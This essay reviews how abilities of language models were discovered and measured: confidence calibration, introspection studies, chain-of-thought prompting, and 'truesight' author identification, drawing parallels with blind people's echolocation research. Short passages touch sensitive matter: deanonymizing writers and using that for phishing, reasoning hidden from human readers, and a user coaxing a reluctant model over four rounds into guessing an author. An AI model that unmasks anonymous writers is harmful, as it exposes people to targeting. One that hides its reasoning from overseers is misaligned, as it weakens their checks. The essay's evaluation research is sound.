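| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 15% |

The most accurate model had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate model had the most informative. This may not be a general pattern, because the two rankings were unrelated on the other set of questions. Recorded confidence is of little use if answers are marked unreliably. In earlier versions of the paper, the rankings were exact opposites, until Cacioli found that the marking program was rejecting right answers that came inside a longer sentence, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

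Cacioli also ranked the models by how much their accuracy improved when they could decline low-confidence questions. This ranking exactly matched the one for informativeness. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two rankings of four models would agree by chance one time in 24 and both measures come from the same answers. It does show why informativeness matters in practice, since a user may prefer a less accurate model that can tell when to decline.

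Whether token probabilities count as metacognition is debatable. Cacioli calls them a measure of fluency, and a model might assign high probabilities to an answer simply because it resembles common text. But people, too, may judge their own memory by how easily fragments come to mind. Cacioli therefore adopts a definition also used in research on animals, which requires only that some internal signal separate right answers from wrong ones. I accept this as a definition of monitoring, but it leaves out control. Hou and colleagues note that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities show that a model acts on what it has monitored.

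### Reports about internal states

A model's claim that it is thinking about something in particular is much harder to check than a confidence rating, which can be compared with whether the answer was right. The model was trained on many human descriptions of thinking and could be imitating them, which makes the claim even harder to check.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this in 2025 by planting the thought. He recorded a model's pattern of internal activity for a concept, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

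The model sometimes reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept. Lindsey used this to answer the objection that the injection only pushed the model to talk about the concept, and that the model then inferred the injection from its own words. This is decent evidence that the model had some access to its internal state, but most trials failed, and nothing in ordinary use resembles having a thought injected.

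Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such access in a 2025 study of 21 open-weight models. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical and compared its replies with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's probabilities, but they did not. The two studies tested different models on different kinds of state, so both may be right.

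### Tested before it was named

People could presumably judge their own knowledge long before anyone wrote about it. Reports are at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates says that he does not think he knows what he does not know. Hart ran a controlled test of one part of the ability in 1965, before it had the general name "metacognition", which was in use by 1976. The name helped researchers connect work on recall, study habits and reading that might otherwise have stayed separate, although how far these draw on one ability remains uncertain.

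The older tests lacked only one column on the answer sheet, but nobody could fill it in after the test-takers had left. With a language model, evaluators can often recover the missing data by running the model again. Hou and colleagues did this for missing probabilities, and more than 95% of the responses matched the originals. But an evaluator still has to think of the variable to record, and the developer has to give her access to it.

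Metacognition already had a name when language models were first tested for it. Token probabilities have been available for as long as the models have, and in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues published both an early report of the skill and a serious test of it. For models' reports about their other internal states, the date of the first adequate test is still open.

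## The obstacle sense of blind people, long credited to the wrong sense

A language model's account of its own workings is hard to check, and people can also be wrong about how they do things. Some blind people can detect a wall before they touch it. For two centuries, many of them and most of the scholars who wrote about them thought this ability came from sensations on the face. In the 1940s, psychologists at Cornell University showed that it came from hearing.

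### Two centuries of "facial vision"

The French philosopher Denis Diderot published the first account of the obstacle sense in 1749. A blind acquaintance of his could detect objects and judge their distance, and Diderot thought the man felt the action of the air on his face. Early writers accepted this explanation without question. In 1872 the writer Levy, who had the ability himself, called it "perceptio facialis", and in English it became known as "facial vision" or the "obstacle sense".

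Early experiments disagreed about which sense was responsible. In 1893 Dresslar covered people's faces in one test and plugged their ears in another, and concluded that they relied on sound. MacDougall repeated the work in 1904 and found that covering the face made a difference but plugging the ears didn't. In 1907 Truschel argued for hearing, Kunz for pressure on the skin and Krogius for heat. Romains proposed in 1924 that the skin contains tiny eyes. A later review counted fourteen theories.

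Asking blind people did not identify the sense either. When Villey questioned soldiers blinded in the First World War, a quarter said they detected obstacles by ear, a quarter by touch and half by both.

Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach told this history in their 1944 Cornell paper, which the American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin Number 13* (1966) reprints with three follow-up studies. They complained that theory had prejudiced the interpretation of results, and Dolanski's 1931 work is a good example. His participants failed to notice approaching discs when he covered or plugged their ears, but he still concluded that they were perceiving small muscles tightening in the skin.

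### The walk towards the board

The Cornell researchers also had theories, but they disagreed. Supa, who was blind, was convinced that he detected obstacles by hearing. Dallenbach favoured pressure because of an unpublished study he had done in 1914. Cotzin was new to the question.

Supa was also one of the four participants. Another was Edward Smallwood, a blind student who believed he felt obstacles on his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. The other two, Patricia Cain and John Dallenbach, were sighted graduate students who could not detect obstacles while blindfolded and doubted they could learn to.

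All four participants wore blindfolds. They walked down a long hall towards a hardboard screen four feet wide and raised their right arm when they first noticed it. They then went as close as they could without touching it. The researchers varied the starting point and the position of the screen. On some trials they removed the screen without telling the participants, none of whom reported one.

They also had to remove clues unrelated to the theories. The smell of varnished plywood revealed its presence, so they used hardboard. Supa could feel the carpet tighten near the feet of the screen, so they moved the feet off the carpet.

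The sighted students began to succeed within about ten attempts. Smallwood was by far the best of the four. He had said that quiet helped him, but he noticed the screen from an average of 17 feet away in shoes on a wooden floor and only 8 feet away in socks on thick carpet.

The researchers then removed one source of information at a time:

- To keep moving air off the skin, they hung a heavy felt veil around the participant's head and covered the hands with gauntlets. The veil stopped the draught from an electric fan but let most sound through.
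- To block hearing, they plugged the ears with rubber and metal defenders, beeswax and cotton, and put muffs on top. The face stayed bare.
- To hide the echoes without plugging the ears, they played a steady tone through headphones.
- To leave nothing but sound, they sat the participant in a soundproof room. Cotzin walked towards a wall carrying a microphone, and the participant listened through headphones and said when the wall was near.

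The table gives the average distance, in feet, at which each person first noticed the obstacle. The first two rows are for shoes on the wooden floor.

| Condition | Smallwood | Supa | Cain | John Dallenbach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfold only | 17.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Skin covered | 8.6 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Ears plugged | never | never | never | never |
| Tone in the ears | never | never | never | never |
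| Sound only | 10.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

Everybody still found the screen with their skin covered, so they did not need to feel the air. Smallwood did much worse than before, but this is weak evidence for his own theory that he sensed obstacles through his skin, because the veil also muffled his hearing and Supa improved under it.

With plugged ears, all four walked into the screen on each of a hundred trials. Cain had at first detected it in seven trials by blowing hard and feeling her breath come back, but she failed all seven when the researchers made her repeat them with her lips closed. Smallwood, whose forehead was still uncovered, reported no sensations and walked with his hands held up in front of him.

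With the tone playing, participants hit the screen every time even though their ears were working normally, so a defender of facial vision could not blame the collisions on hearing loss dulling the skin. In the microphone experiment, people could detect the wall by sound alone.

### Hearing, or pressure inside the ear?

Tests with earplugs could not rule out William James's 1890 suggestion that people feel obstacles as pressure on the eardrum, because an earplug blocks pressure as well as sound. In 1947 Philip Worchel and Karl Dallenbach therefore tested ten blind and deaf people who had normal outer ears and were used to getting about alone. Nine could not detect a wall and did not learn to in 300 trials.

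The tenth participant, Francis Bates, noticed the wall every time from about a foot away. He directed an organisation for deaf-blind people, had chosen the other participants, and was sure that he had facial vision. But he could see a little light. In a darkened hall he began walking into the screen, which he explained by saying that darkness affected his nerves. The researchers then made him a shield that let in light from above but hid the screen, and he walked into the screen on every trial. He later wrote that "what I had thought was 'facial vision' was really light perception".

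In 1950, Cotzin and Dallenbach then asked what people were listening for. They replaced the footsteps with a loudspeaker on a silent, motor-driven carriage. Listeners could stop the carriage short of the wall when the loudspeaker played a hiss containing all audible frequencies or a very high tone of 10,000 hertz, but not when it played tones of 8,000 hertz or lower. The listeners said the pitch rose as the loudspeaker neared the wall.

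In the last of the reprinted studies, from 1953, Carol Ammons, Worchel and Dallenbach took twenty students outdoors. All of them learned to detect the screen when they were only blindfolded. The researchers then plugged the ears of one group of ten, and nine again reached the standard for having learned. Trials without a screen showed that several of the nine had been guessing, but a few really could detect it. When the researchers retested the six most promising students at night, all six failed. By day, they seem to have been using the screen's smell or the warmth of the sun on it.

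Removing a source of information therefore shows what people rely on under the conditions of the test, but they may find a substitute given time. The experimenter also has to suspect the right source. Worchel and Dallenbach would have credited Bates with facial vision if they had trusted his blindfold.

### Griffin's bats

Zoologists had a similar puzzle with bats. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats he had blinded still flew around obstacles. He and others worked out that the ears mattered, but *Sound as sight* (2015) explains that nobody knew how the bats used them, because bats rarely make a sound that people can hear.

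Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos solved this at Harvard with a detector for ultrasound, sound too high for human ears. When they pointed it at a flying bat, it picked up a stream of pulses. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* describes what they did next. They counted collisions as bats flew through rows of wires, and confirmed that the animals needed their ears. Then they tied the bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. The bats were completely disoriented until a tiny crack appeared in the seal.

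Some scientists did not believe that bats navigate by echoes. Griffin later recalled, according to Science News, that most people found the comparison between bats and the latest military electronics "emotionally repugnant". In 1944 he proposed the word "echolocation" for finding obstacles by their echoes, whether by bats, people or radar. Supa and colleagues cited the bat experiments in their paper that year to support their finding that blind people detect obstacles by hearing.

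Spallanzani's method was sound. He could plug a bat's ears, but he had no instrument to detect its calls. For about 150 years, nobody could explain how his blinded bats flew, but their flight was good evidence throughout that they had some ability nobody had identified.

### Human echolocation today

People can use echoes from footsteps, cane taps or background noise, but most current research concerns clicks made with the mouth. An echo from an object at distance $d$ has to travel there and back, so at a speed of 343 metres a second it arrives after

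$$t=\frac{2d}{343}\ \text{seconds}$$

The echo from an object one metre away returns in about six thousandths of a second, which is usually too soon to hear it as a separate sound. That may help explain why so many people did not realise they were listening. According to a bulletin from the American Foundation for the Blind (1964), listeners often felt pressure on the face and noticed no change in sound. By then, schools for blind children were teaching the skill.

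In *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021), twelve blind and fourteen sighted people, aged 21 to 79, trained for twenty sessions over ten weeks. They used clicks to judge which of two discs was larger and how a plank was tilted, found their way through virtual mazes, and practised in real buildings and streets. Both groups improved considerably, and some participants came close to experts with more than ten years of daily use. Neither age nor blindness limited how fast people learned. Three months later, all the blind participants said they got around better, and 83% reported more independence and wellbeing, though the survey had no untrained group for comparison. The benefit seems fairly specific. *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* (Thaler and Norman, 2021) found that the training did not make blind people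 better at locating ordinary sounds.

The same training also changed brain activity. For *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) scanned participants before and after the ten weeks while they listened to recorded clicks, some with echoes and some without. After training, the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, responded more strongly to echoes. This happened in both blind and sighted people, so it does not depend on long blindness. The scans show that the area is active, but not whether people need it for echolocation. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt the area and see whether performance falls, much as the Cornell team did with the ears.

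*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2026) examines how expert echolocators combine information from successive clicks. Four blind experts and 21 sighted novices heard artificial clicks and echoes through earphones and said whether a virtual object was to the left or right. Three of the experts, blind since infancy, were right 88% to 99.5% of the time, while the novices were close to chance at 52%. Two of those three could detect smaller angles when they heard more clicks, up to about eight, which suggests they were combining information across clicks.

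The fourth expert, who lost his sight at 14, was right only 56.5% of the time, although he has echolocated for 24 years and teaches it. García-Lázaro and Teng point to the later onset of his blindness. He may also have scored poorly because he relies on making his own clicks and turning his head, which the test did not allow. An evaluator with only this test would have rated him barely above an untrained person.

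### A real skill with the wrong explanation

The blind people who described facial vision could detect obstacles, and the feeling on the face was often a reliable sign of one. Smallwood, who said that a wall "casts a shadow on my forehead", found walls better than anyone else in the study. He was wrong only about the source of the information. The 1953 study concluded that such sensations are imagined and that sounds set them off by association.

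Tests designed from people's descriptions of their abilities can measure the wrong thing. Blind people's descriptions of the obstacle sense would lead to a test of how sensitive the face is to pressure, which Kunz measured in 1907. He also measured how well people heard, and still concluded that hearing played no part. An ordinary hearing test finds the faintest tone a person can detect, which reveals little about whether they can use an echo. Cain and John Dallenbach could presumably hear well, but they still walked into the wall at first.

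A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer deserves at least as much caution. Evaluators can apply the Cornell method to models, for example by removing cues from a text to see what a model relies on. They can begin without a name for the skill, as long as they have a performance they cannot explain and some guesses about what information makes it possible.

### Named twice

Nobody knows when people first used echoes to find their way. Diderot reported the ability in 1749, and Levy named it after the face in 1872. Dresslar had correctly attributed it to hearing by 1893, but his result did not hold up when MacDougall repeated the work. The first test to rule out the main alternatives appeared in 1944, 195 years after the first report, and Griffin introduced the term "echolocation" the same year. The first name came 72 years before an adequate test, compared with five years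 for theory of mind, and it directed attention to the face for most of that time.

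## Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, then the largest neural network ever trained. The paper reported results on dozens of tests, including arithmetic. Tom Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each kind, showed the model some solved examples followed by a new problem, and counted how often it produced exactly the right number.

| Kind of sum | Right answers |
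|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29% |
| Three one-digit numbers, as in 6 + (4 × 8) | 21% |

The last row is odd because the model made no mistakes adding two-digit numbers but failed four out of five times on calculations with two easy steps.

### Maths lessons in a text game

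Few people could use GPT-3 directly that summer because OpenAI was still admitting users to a trial. Many others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. In July 2020 the game's creator, Nick Walton, announced "Dragon", a version that ran on a model based on GPT-3 (Mind Matters, 2020).

Players could type anything, and some typed maths problems. The model got most multiplications wrong when asked directly, but it could often solve them if the player set up a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem. One such character was Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese cartoon. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dates the discovery to that same month. The Atlantic retold the story in April 2026 under the title *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

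Gwern wrote that page after the event, but an academic paper from February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell), supports the date. It credits two people with demonstrations in 2020. One was a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who used AI Dungeon dialogues to make the model split problems into steps and check possible answers one by one.

The other was Zachary Robertson, whose *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes how he got the game's model to add up a list of numbers. He asked it for a method with two steps and helped it when it explained the first step badly. Then he had one copy of the model pick out the next number while another kept the running total. The model managed small additions but struggled with large ones. Robertson told a commenter that he had almost quit several times before he found prompts that worked. Another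 reader pasted his opening question into a new game and got nothing useful.

These reports are good evidence that people noticed the effect in 2020 but weak evidence of its size, because nobody counted successes and failures. The game's makers had also trained its version of GPT-3 further on adventure stories, and according to Gwern, the first reply to a player's own prompt always came from the older GPT-2. These differences could make GPT-3 look worse than it was. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 could not answer. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

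On 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020) drew a general lesson for GPT-3's users: sampling, which means having the model generate text, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

### From a trick to a measurement

In the game, a person had to guide the model through each problem. Reynolds and McDonell wanted a prompt that would work without this guidance, and proposed all-purpose openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They did not measure how much this helped with maths. In their printed example, the task is to find $f(f(3))$, where $f(x)=x\times x$. GPT-3 split the problem into steps and worked out that $f(3)=9$, but concluded that the answer was 27 instead of 81.

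Other researchers measured related effects in 2021. *Thinking Aloud* (Betz, Richardson and Voigt, 2021) found that even GPT-2 reasoned better when it first generated some text about the problem. Later that year, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write their working in a "scratchpad" before answering, mostly by training them to do so, but in some tests by giving them only solved examples in the prompt. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces the practice of training models on written explanations back to 2017. The novelty was that a large model could write out its reasoning without being trained to.

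Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the technique "chain-of-thought prompting" in January 2022. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues might have done, but wrote out the reasoning before each answer. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary if they added "Let's think step by step" after the question.

One of Kojima's problems is to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has if he has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When the prompt ended by asking for the number, the model answered 8. When it ended with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that 8 of the 16 balls were golf balls and that 4 of those were blue.

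Both teams used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. Kojima and colleagues also used an easier set called MultiArith.

| Study | Model | Test | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 18% | 57% |
| Wei | GPT-3, later version | GSM8K | 16% | 47% |
| Kojima | GPT-3, later version | GSM8K | 10% | 41% |
| Kojima | GPT-3, later version | MultiArith | 18% | 79% |
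| Kojima | GPT-3, original | MultiArith | about 3% | about 20% |

PaLM was one of Google's largest language models at the time. The later version of GPT-3 had received extra training in following instructions.

Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases on MultiArith. The model scored 72% with Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps, which was by then more than a year old. It scored about 16% with "Abrakadabra!", slightly worse than with no phrase.

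### A missing way of asking

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on thousands of sums, but each solved example in the prompt gave a question followed immediately by its answer, so the model answered immediately too. Adding more sums in this format would have left the chance of detecting step-by-step reasoning close to zero.

OpenAI tested this way because a program can mark thousands of short answers. Reynolds and McDonell accepted that researchers needed such tests to compare models. But they objected that the format makes a model commit to an answer with its first word, whereas a person taking the same test can think before writing or use scratch paper. They suspected that this was partly why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice exam, although its free-form writing seemed to show a great deal of knowledge.

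A base model is also unlikely to show its working unprompted, because it imitates the text it learned from and, as Gwern points out, people rarely publish their rough calculations. Smaller details of the prompt mattered too. Putting commas in long numbers greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic because it changed how the tokenizer split the digits.

As with theory of mind, ordinary language already described the skill. Schoolteachers call it "showing your working". Evaluators had applied the idea to pupils but not to a program that predicts text.

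### Why written steps help

GPT-3 does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. It passes the text so far once through a fixed stack of layers to predict the next token.

Suppose the question is 83 × 42. The answer is 3,486, and the model has to write the 3 first. To get that digit reliably, it must in effect do the whole multiplication, including the carrying, in a single pass. If it writes out the steps, it can first work out 83 × 40 = 3,320, then 83 × 2 = 166, and then add the two. Each result becomes part of the text, so the next pass can read it instead of computing it again.

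Extra passes alone don't explain the gain from written steps. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with written steps. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it more passes but no useful text to build on, it scored 6.4%. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The gain therefore depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer.

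The steps also have to be mostly right. If a problem takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability $p^n$. For five steps:

$$0.5^5\approx 3\% \qquad 0.9^5\approx 59\% \qquad 0.99^5\approx 95\%$$

Gwern uses this calculation to explain why small models gained so little. Wei and colleagues found no benefit in the smallest version of PaLM, which has 8 billion parameters. It wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

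### Did the prompt create the ability?

A sceptic can object that the skill came from the people prompting GPT-3 in 2020, not from the model. One reader of Robertson's post warned at the time that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. This was a fair criticism of the dialogues, because a good tutor can lead a pupil who understands very little to a right answer, and Robertson had asked for a two-step method, noticed the model's errors and decided what to ask next.

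The objection is weaker against Wei and colleagues, whose eight examples show the model how to lay out a solution but solve none of the test problems. Against Kojima and colleagues, I think it mostly fails. Their five-word prompt contains no arithmetic and is the same for every problem, so it can't be the source of hundreds of right answers. The model's parameters did not change either, so whatever it used to work out that the juggler had four blue golf balls was already in the model.

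Instruction training probably explains part of the difference between 20% and 79% on MultiArith, since the highest score came from the later version of GPT-3, which had received it. But the skill did not come from that training alone, because the original model improved as well, and so did PaLM, which Google had trained only to predict text.

Reynolds and McDonell also argued that even examples mostly tell a model which task to do rather than teach it the task. They asked GPT-3 models to translate French into English and scored the results by their overlap with human translations. The larger of their two models scored 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's format, and 33.3 with no examples and only the labels "French:" and "English:". The smaller model did slightly better with the examples, and this was a single task, but the larger model could not have learned French from two labels.

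The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "ability". For most purposes, someone who can multiply large numbers on paper but not in her head can multiply. An assessor who wants to know what harm a model could do should count whatever its users can get from it by typing five more words. The direct-answer score, which researchers still measure, is the right one for judging how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues which estimated that, without written reasoning, leading models have an even chance of solving problems about three minutes long.

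Training is a harder case than prompting, because it changes the model. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of them trained to reason. The trained versions were more often right on the first attempt, but when both had a great many attempts at each problem, the base models solved at least as many problems. Much of the training had made the models more reliable at something they could already do. The models were fairly small, and the result may not hold for the much longer training developers use now.

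### From prompt to product

Users soon no longer needed to type the phrase. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on text that contained worked reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Other companies released similar models within months.

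In 2020, GPT-3 usually failed at 6 + (4 × 8). By 2026, leading models normally reasoned step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that such models were still new in 2024, and that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026.

The written steps may become less important again. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". With this technique, a model runs its text through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so the computation per token is no longer fixed. The model could then do more reasoning without writing it down, and people would have less to read when checking what it is doing.

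### Eighteen months to a name

Later tests of the original GPT-3 indicate that it could reason step by step by the end of its training, before May 2020. Players reported the skill in July 2020. In 2021, Betz and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on GPT-2, and Nye and colleagues ran them on larger models. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the skill its usual name and tested it on several large models.

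Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes the long gap between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper as a sign that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. The gap is a little misleading, because users noticed the skill within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, and most of the delay came after they reported it. But they noticed it only once the model was in public use, while playing a game.

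## Recognising who wrote a text

Users of GPT-4's base model also discovered a skill by accident while writing. When they gave the model a draft to continue, the continuation occasionally contained their own name.

### A name in the next line

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, tried the base model as a writing assistant by simulating a conversation about a text he was working on. The simulated assistant repeatedly identified Drexler as the author. A programmer well known among Haskell users gave the model two paragraphs of a blog post she was planning. After about two rounds, it produced a link containing her name that pointed to her drafts.

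Users called this "truesight", a word that fantasy games use for seeing through disguises. They meant a model's ability to infer a surprising amount about whatever produced its prompt, such as the writer's motives or situation as well as their identity.

It isn't clear that anyone kept a record of either incident. But in early 2024, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus measured a similar case. Janus took a comment of about 300 words that Gwern had posted on a forum, added the words "comment by", and checked the probabilities that the GPT-4 base model assigned to the next token. The model assigned about 92% to the beginning of Gwern's name. For a comment on the same page by Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, it assigned about 6% to her name.

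Gwern was an easy target. He had posted more than 11,000 comments on that forum, and the model might have named him whenever somebody discussed language models. Janus therefore also compared how probable each name was after the right comment and after the wrong one:

$$\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{that person's comment})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{the other person's comment})}$$

A model that named Gwern at its usual rate would score about 1. The GPT-4 base model scored about 35 for Gwern and about 1,100 for Barnes, so Barnes's 6% was a bigger change relative to the model's starting point than Gwern's 92%. A weaker base model, whose training text ended at the same date, scored only about 4 for each.

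### Watching before testing

An essay on an AI safety forum had prompted this exchange. It used the stories about Drexler and the programmer to argue that most capability evaluations would miss such abilities. Evaluators usually give a fixed set of tasks to a model trained as a chat assistant. Base models, which continue a document, don't get this training. It discourages bold guesses because developers don't want models to make things up, and naming the author of an unsigned paragraph looks a lot like that.

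The essay compared controlled experiments on animals with Jane Goodall's fieldwork. A controlled experiment gives a rigorous answer to one question. Goodall spent years living near wild chimpanzees and wrote down as much as she could about what they did. Her kind of observation is less rigorous, but it can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about. According to the essay, experiments would probably have found the same things eventually, but it matters how long that takes when models improve quickly.

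Guessing who wrote a text could help a model with phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. Evaluators already test whether a model can research a target and build a fake website. A model might instead work out which anonymous account belongs to the target and exploit what it finds there. Evaluators could easily test for that, once somebody had thought of it. In the essay, this example supports the argument that nobody knows all the ways to phish, which answers the objection that guessing authors is a trivial skill and that evaluators should concentrate on dangerous ones such as phishing.

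The Gwern case supports only part of this argument, because ordinary chat models could also identify him as the author. One reader got his name from the public version of GPT-4 ten times out of ten, and from a version of GPT-3.5 nine times out of ten. Chat training had not removed the skill, so it was missed mainly because nobody had thought to test for it. Open observation revealed it, but such anecdotes are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, because people rarely report the times it fails to name the author.

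### Writers who are not famous

In 2024, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested what GPT-3.5 could infer about ordinary writers. They gave the model about 300 words from each of a set of 2012 dating profiles and asked questions such as whether the author was male or female. The baseline in the table comes from guessing according to each group's share of the sample.

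| Trait | Baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age, up to 30 or older | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

The last row shows why a baseline is necessary. Nearly everybody in the sample was straight, and GPT-3.5 guessed otherwise too often.

The researchers also checked two simple explanations for the result on gender. When they removed profiles containing words that revealed the author's gender, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. GPT-3.5 might have read the profiles during training, so they tested it on student essays too recent to be in its training data, and it still got 80% right.

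Robin Staab and colleagues had reported similar results in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). Language models inferred traits such as location and income from Reddit profiles, and their first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Using the models cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators.

### Why predicting the next word teaches this

Nobody trained GPT-4's base model to identify authors. It learned to predict the next token, and people write differently, so a better guess about the writer makes for a better prediction. For an ideal predictor, if $a$ stands for a possible author,

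$$P(\text{next word}\mid\text{text})=\sum_a P(\text{next word}\mid\text{text},a)\,P(a\mid\text{text})$$

The last factor is a guess about who is writing. A poor guess makes the prediction poor, and training corrects the guess. A real model predicts better if it behaves somewhat as though it had a list of authors, though it need not keep one.

Small clues can together identify a writer. Suppose any of a million people could have written a text, all equally likely. The text contains features, such as a spelling, a favourite connective or a pet subject, that are twice as common in one woman's writing as in everybody else's. Each independent clue doubles the odds that she wrote it. Twenty clues multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. Thirty clues make them about a thousand to one in her favour. No single clue would convince a human reader, and few people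 have read enough to know how common each one is.

Real clues overlap, so identifying an author takes more of them than the calculation suggests. The calculation still explains why a longer text helps, and why a model might name the right person but describe poorly how it did so.

*Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark from February 2026, makes the same argument about prediction and then complains that the evidence consists mostly of striking stories. The proposed tests would separate inferring traits from picking an author out of a list of candidates, and would include several controls:

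- To stop names from giving the answer away, the testers would mask people, places and organisations.
- To separate style from topic, they would have writers respond to the same prompts, and would have a model reword some of the texts.
- To rule out memorisation, they would recruit people whose texts had never been online and score them separately from public authors.
- To get an answer from a model that declines to speculate, they would give it fixed options or read its token probabilities.

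The proposal's author followed the checklist in *Measuring what Matters* but had not built the benchmark and did not expect to for at least a year. The proposal also left out an open question that users were about to ask, which is who wrote a text when there is no list of candidates.

### Kelsey Piper's drafts

Whenever a company releases a new model, the journalist Kelsey Piper pastes in some of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about a foreign political comedy, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. OpenAI's model guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

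Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off the model's memory of earlier chats, and a friend got the same result on his own computer.

Claude's explanations were much worse than its answers. It justified one answer by telling Piper that effective altruists, members of a movement concerned with doing good efficiently, famously love the film she had reviewed. Piper doubts that they do. The model could name the right author while being wrong about how it had done so, much as Smallwood could detect walls but wrongly believed he sensed them with his forehead.

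A reader pointed out that Piper had played this guessing game with earlier models and written about it, so Opus 4.7 might have learned that she is a likely answer whenever somebody plays it. Her own drafts can't rule this out, because the right answer was always "Kelsey Piper". When she tried texts by friends who publish little, the model failed, and some of its wrong guesses were Piper or other friends of the writer.

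Other people's texts are a better check. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 named him, although he considers himself a very minor internet personality. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle had to supply 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to be identified. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of the model, lists fast and reliable author identification among the things earlier models failed to do. But in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) found that the current OpenAI and Google models also named him from all three paragraphs he tried. All the models failed on four application essays he had drafted in 2003.

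In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages, translated from Finnish, about testing whether models could identify him. In 30 runs, the model gave his name 12 times, his surname with the wrong first name once, and the name of another Finnish writer 17 times. It had evidently narrowed the candidates to Finns who write about AI but had trouble choosing between them.

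He also cut sentences from the end of a 500-word essay. Removing one oddly constructed sentence lowered the score from six out of twelve to zero, which suggests that style mattered as well as subject. And he found that, given one bland sentence about a conversation with his mother, the model most often guessed Scott Alexander, a bias of the kind Piper's reader suspected.

### Hidden or lost?

The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, seemed to have lost the skill. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that the model refused much more often and never named him when it did guess. One commenter had to persuade it over four rounds before it would guess at all. Its first twenty names did not include his, although Opus 4.7 had identified him with the same prompt. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier named the commenter from 500 words of another text.

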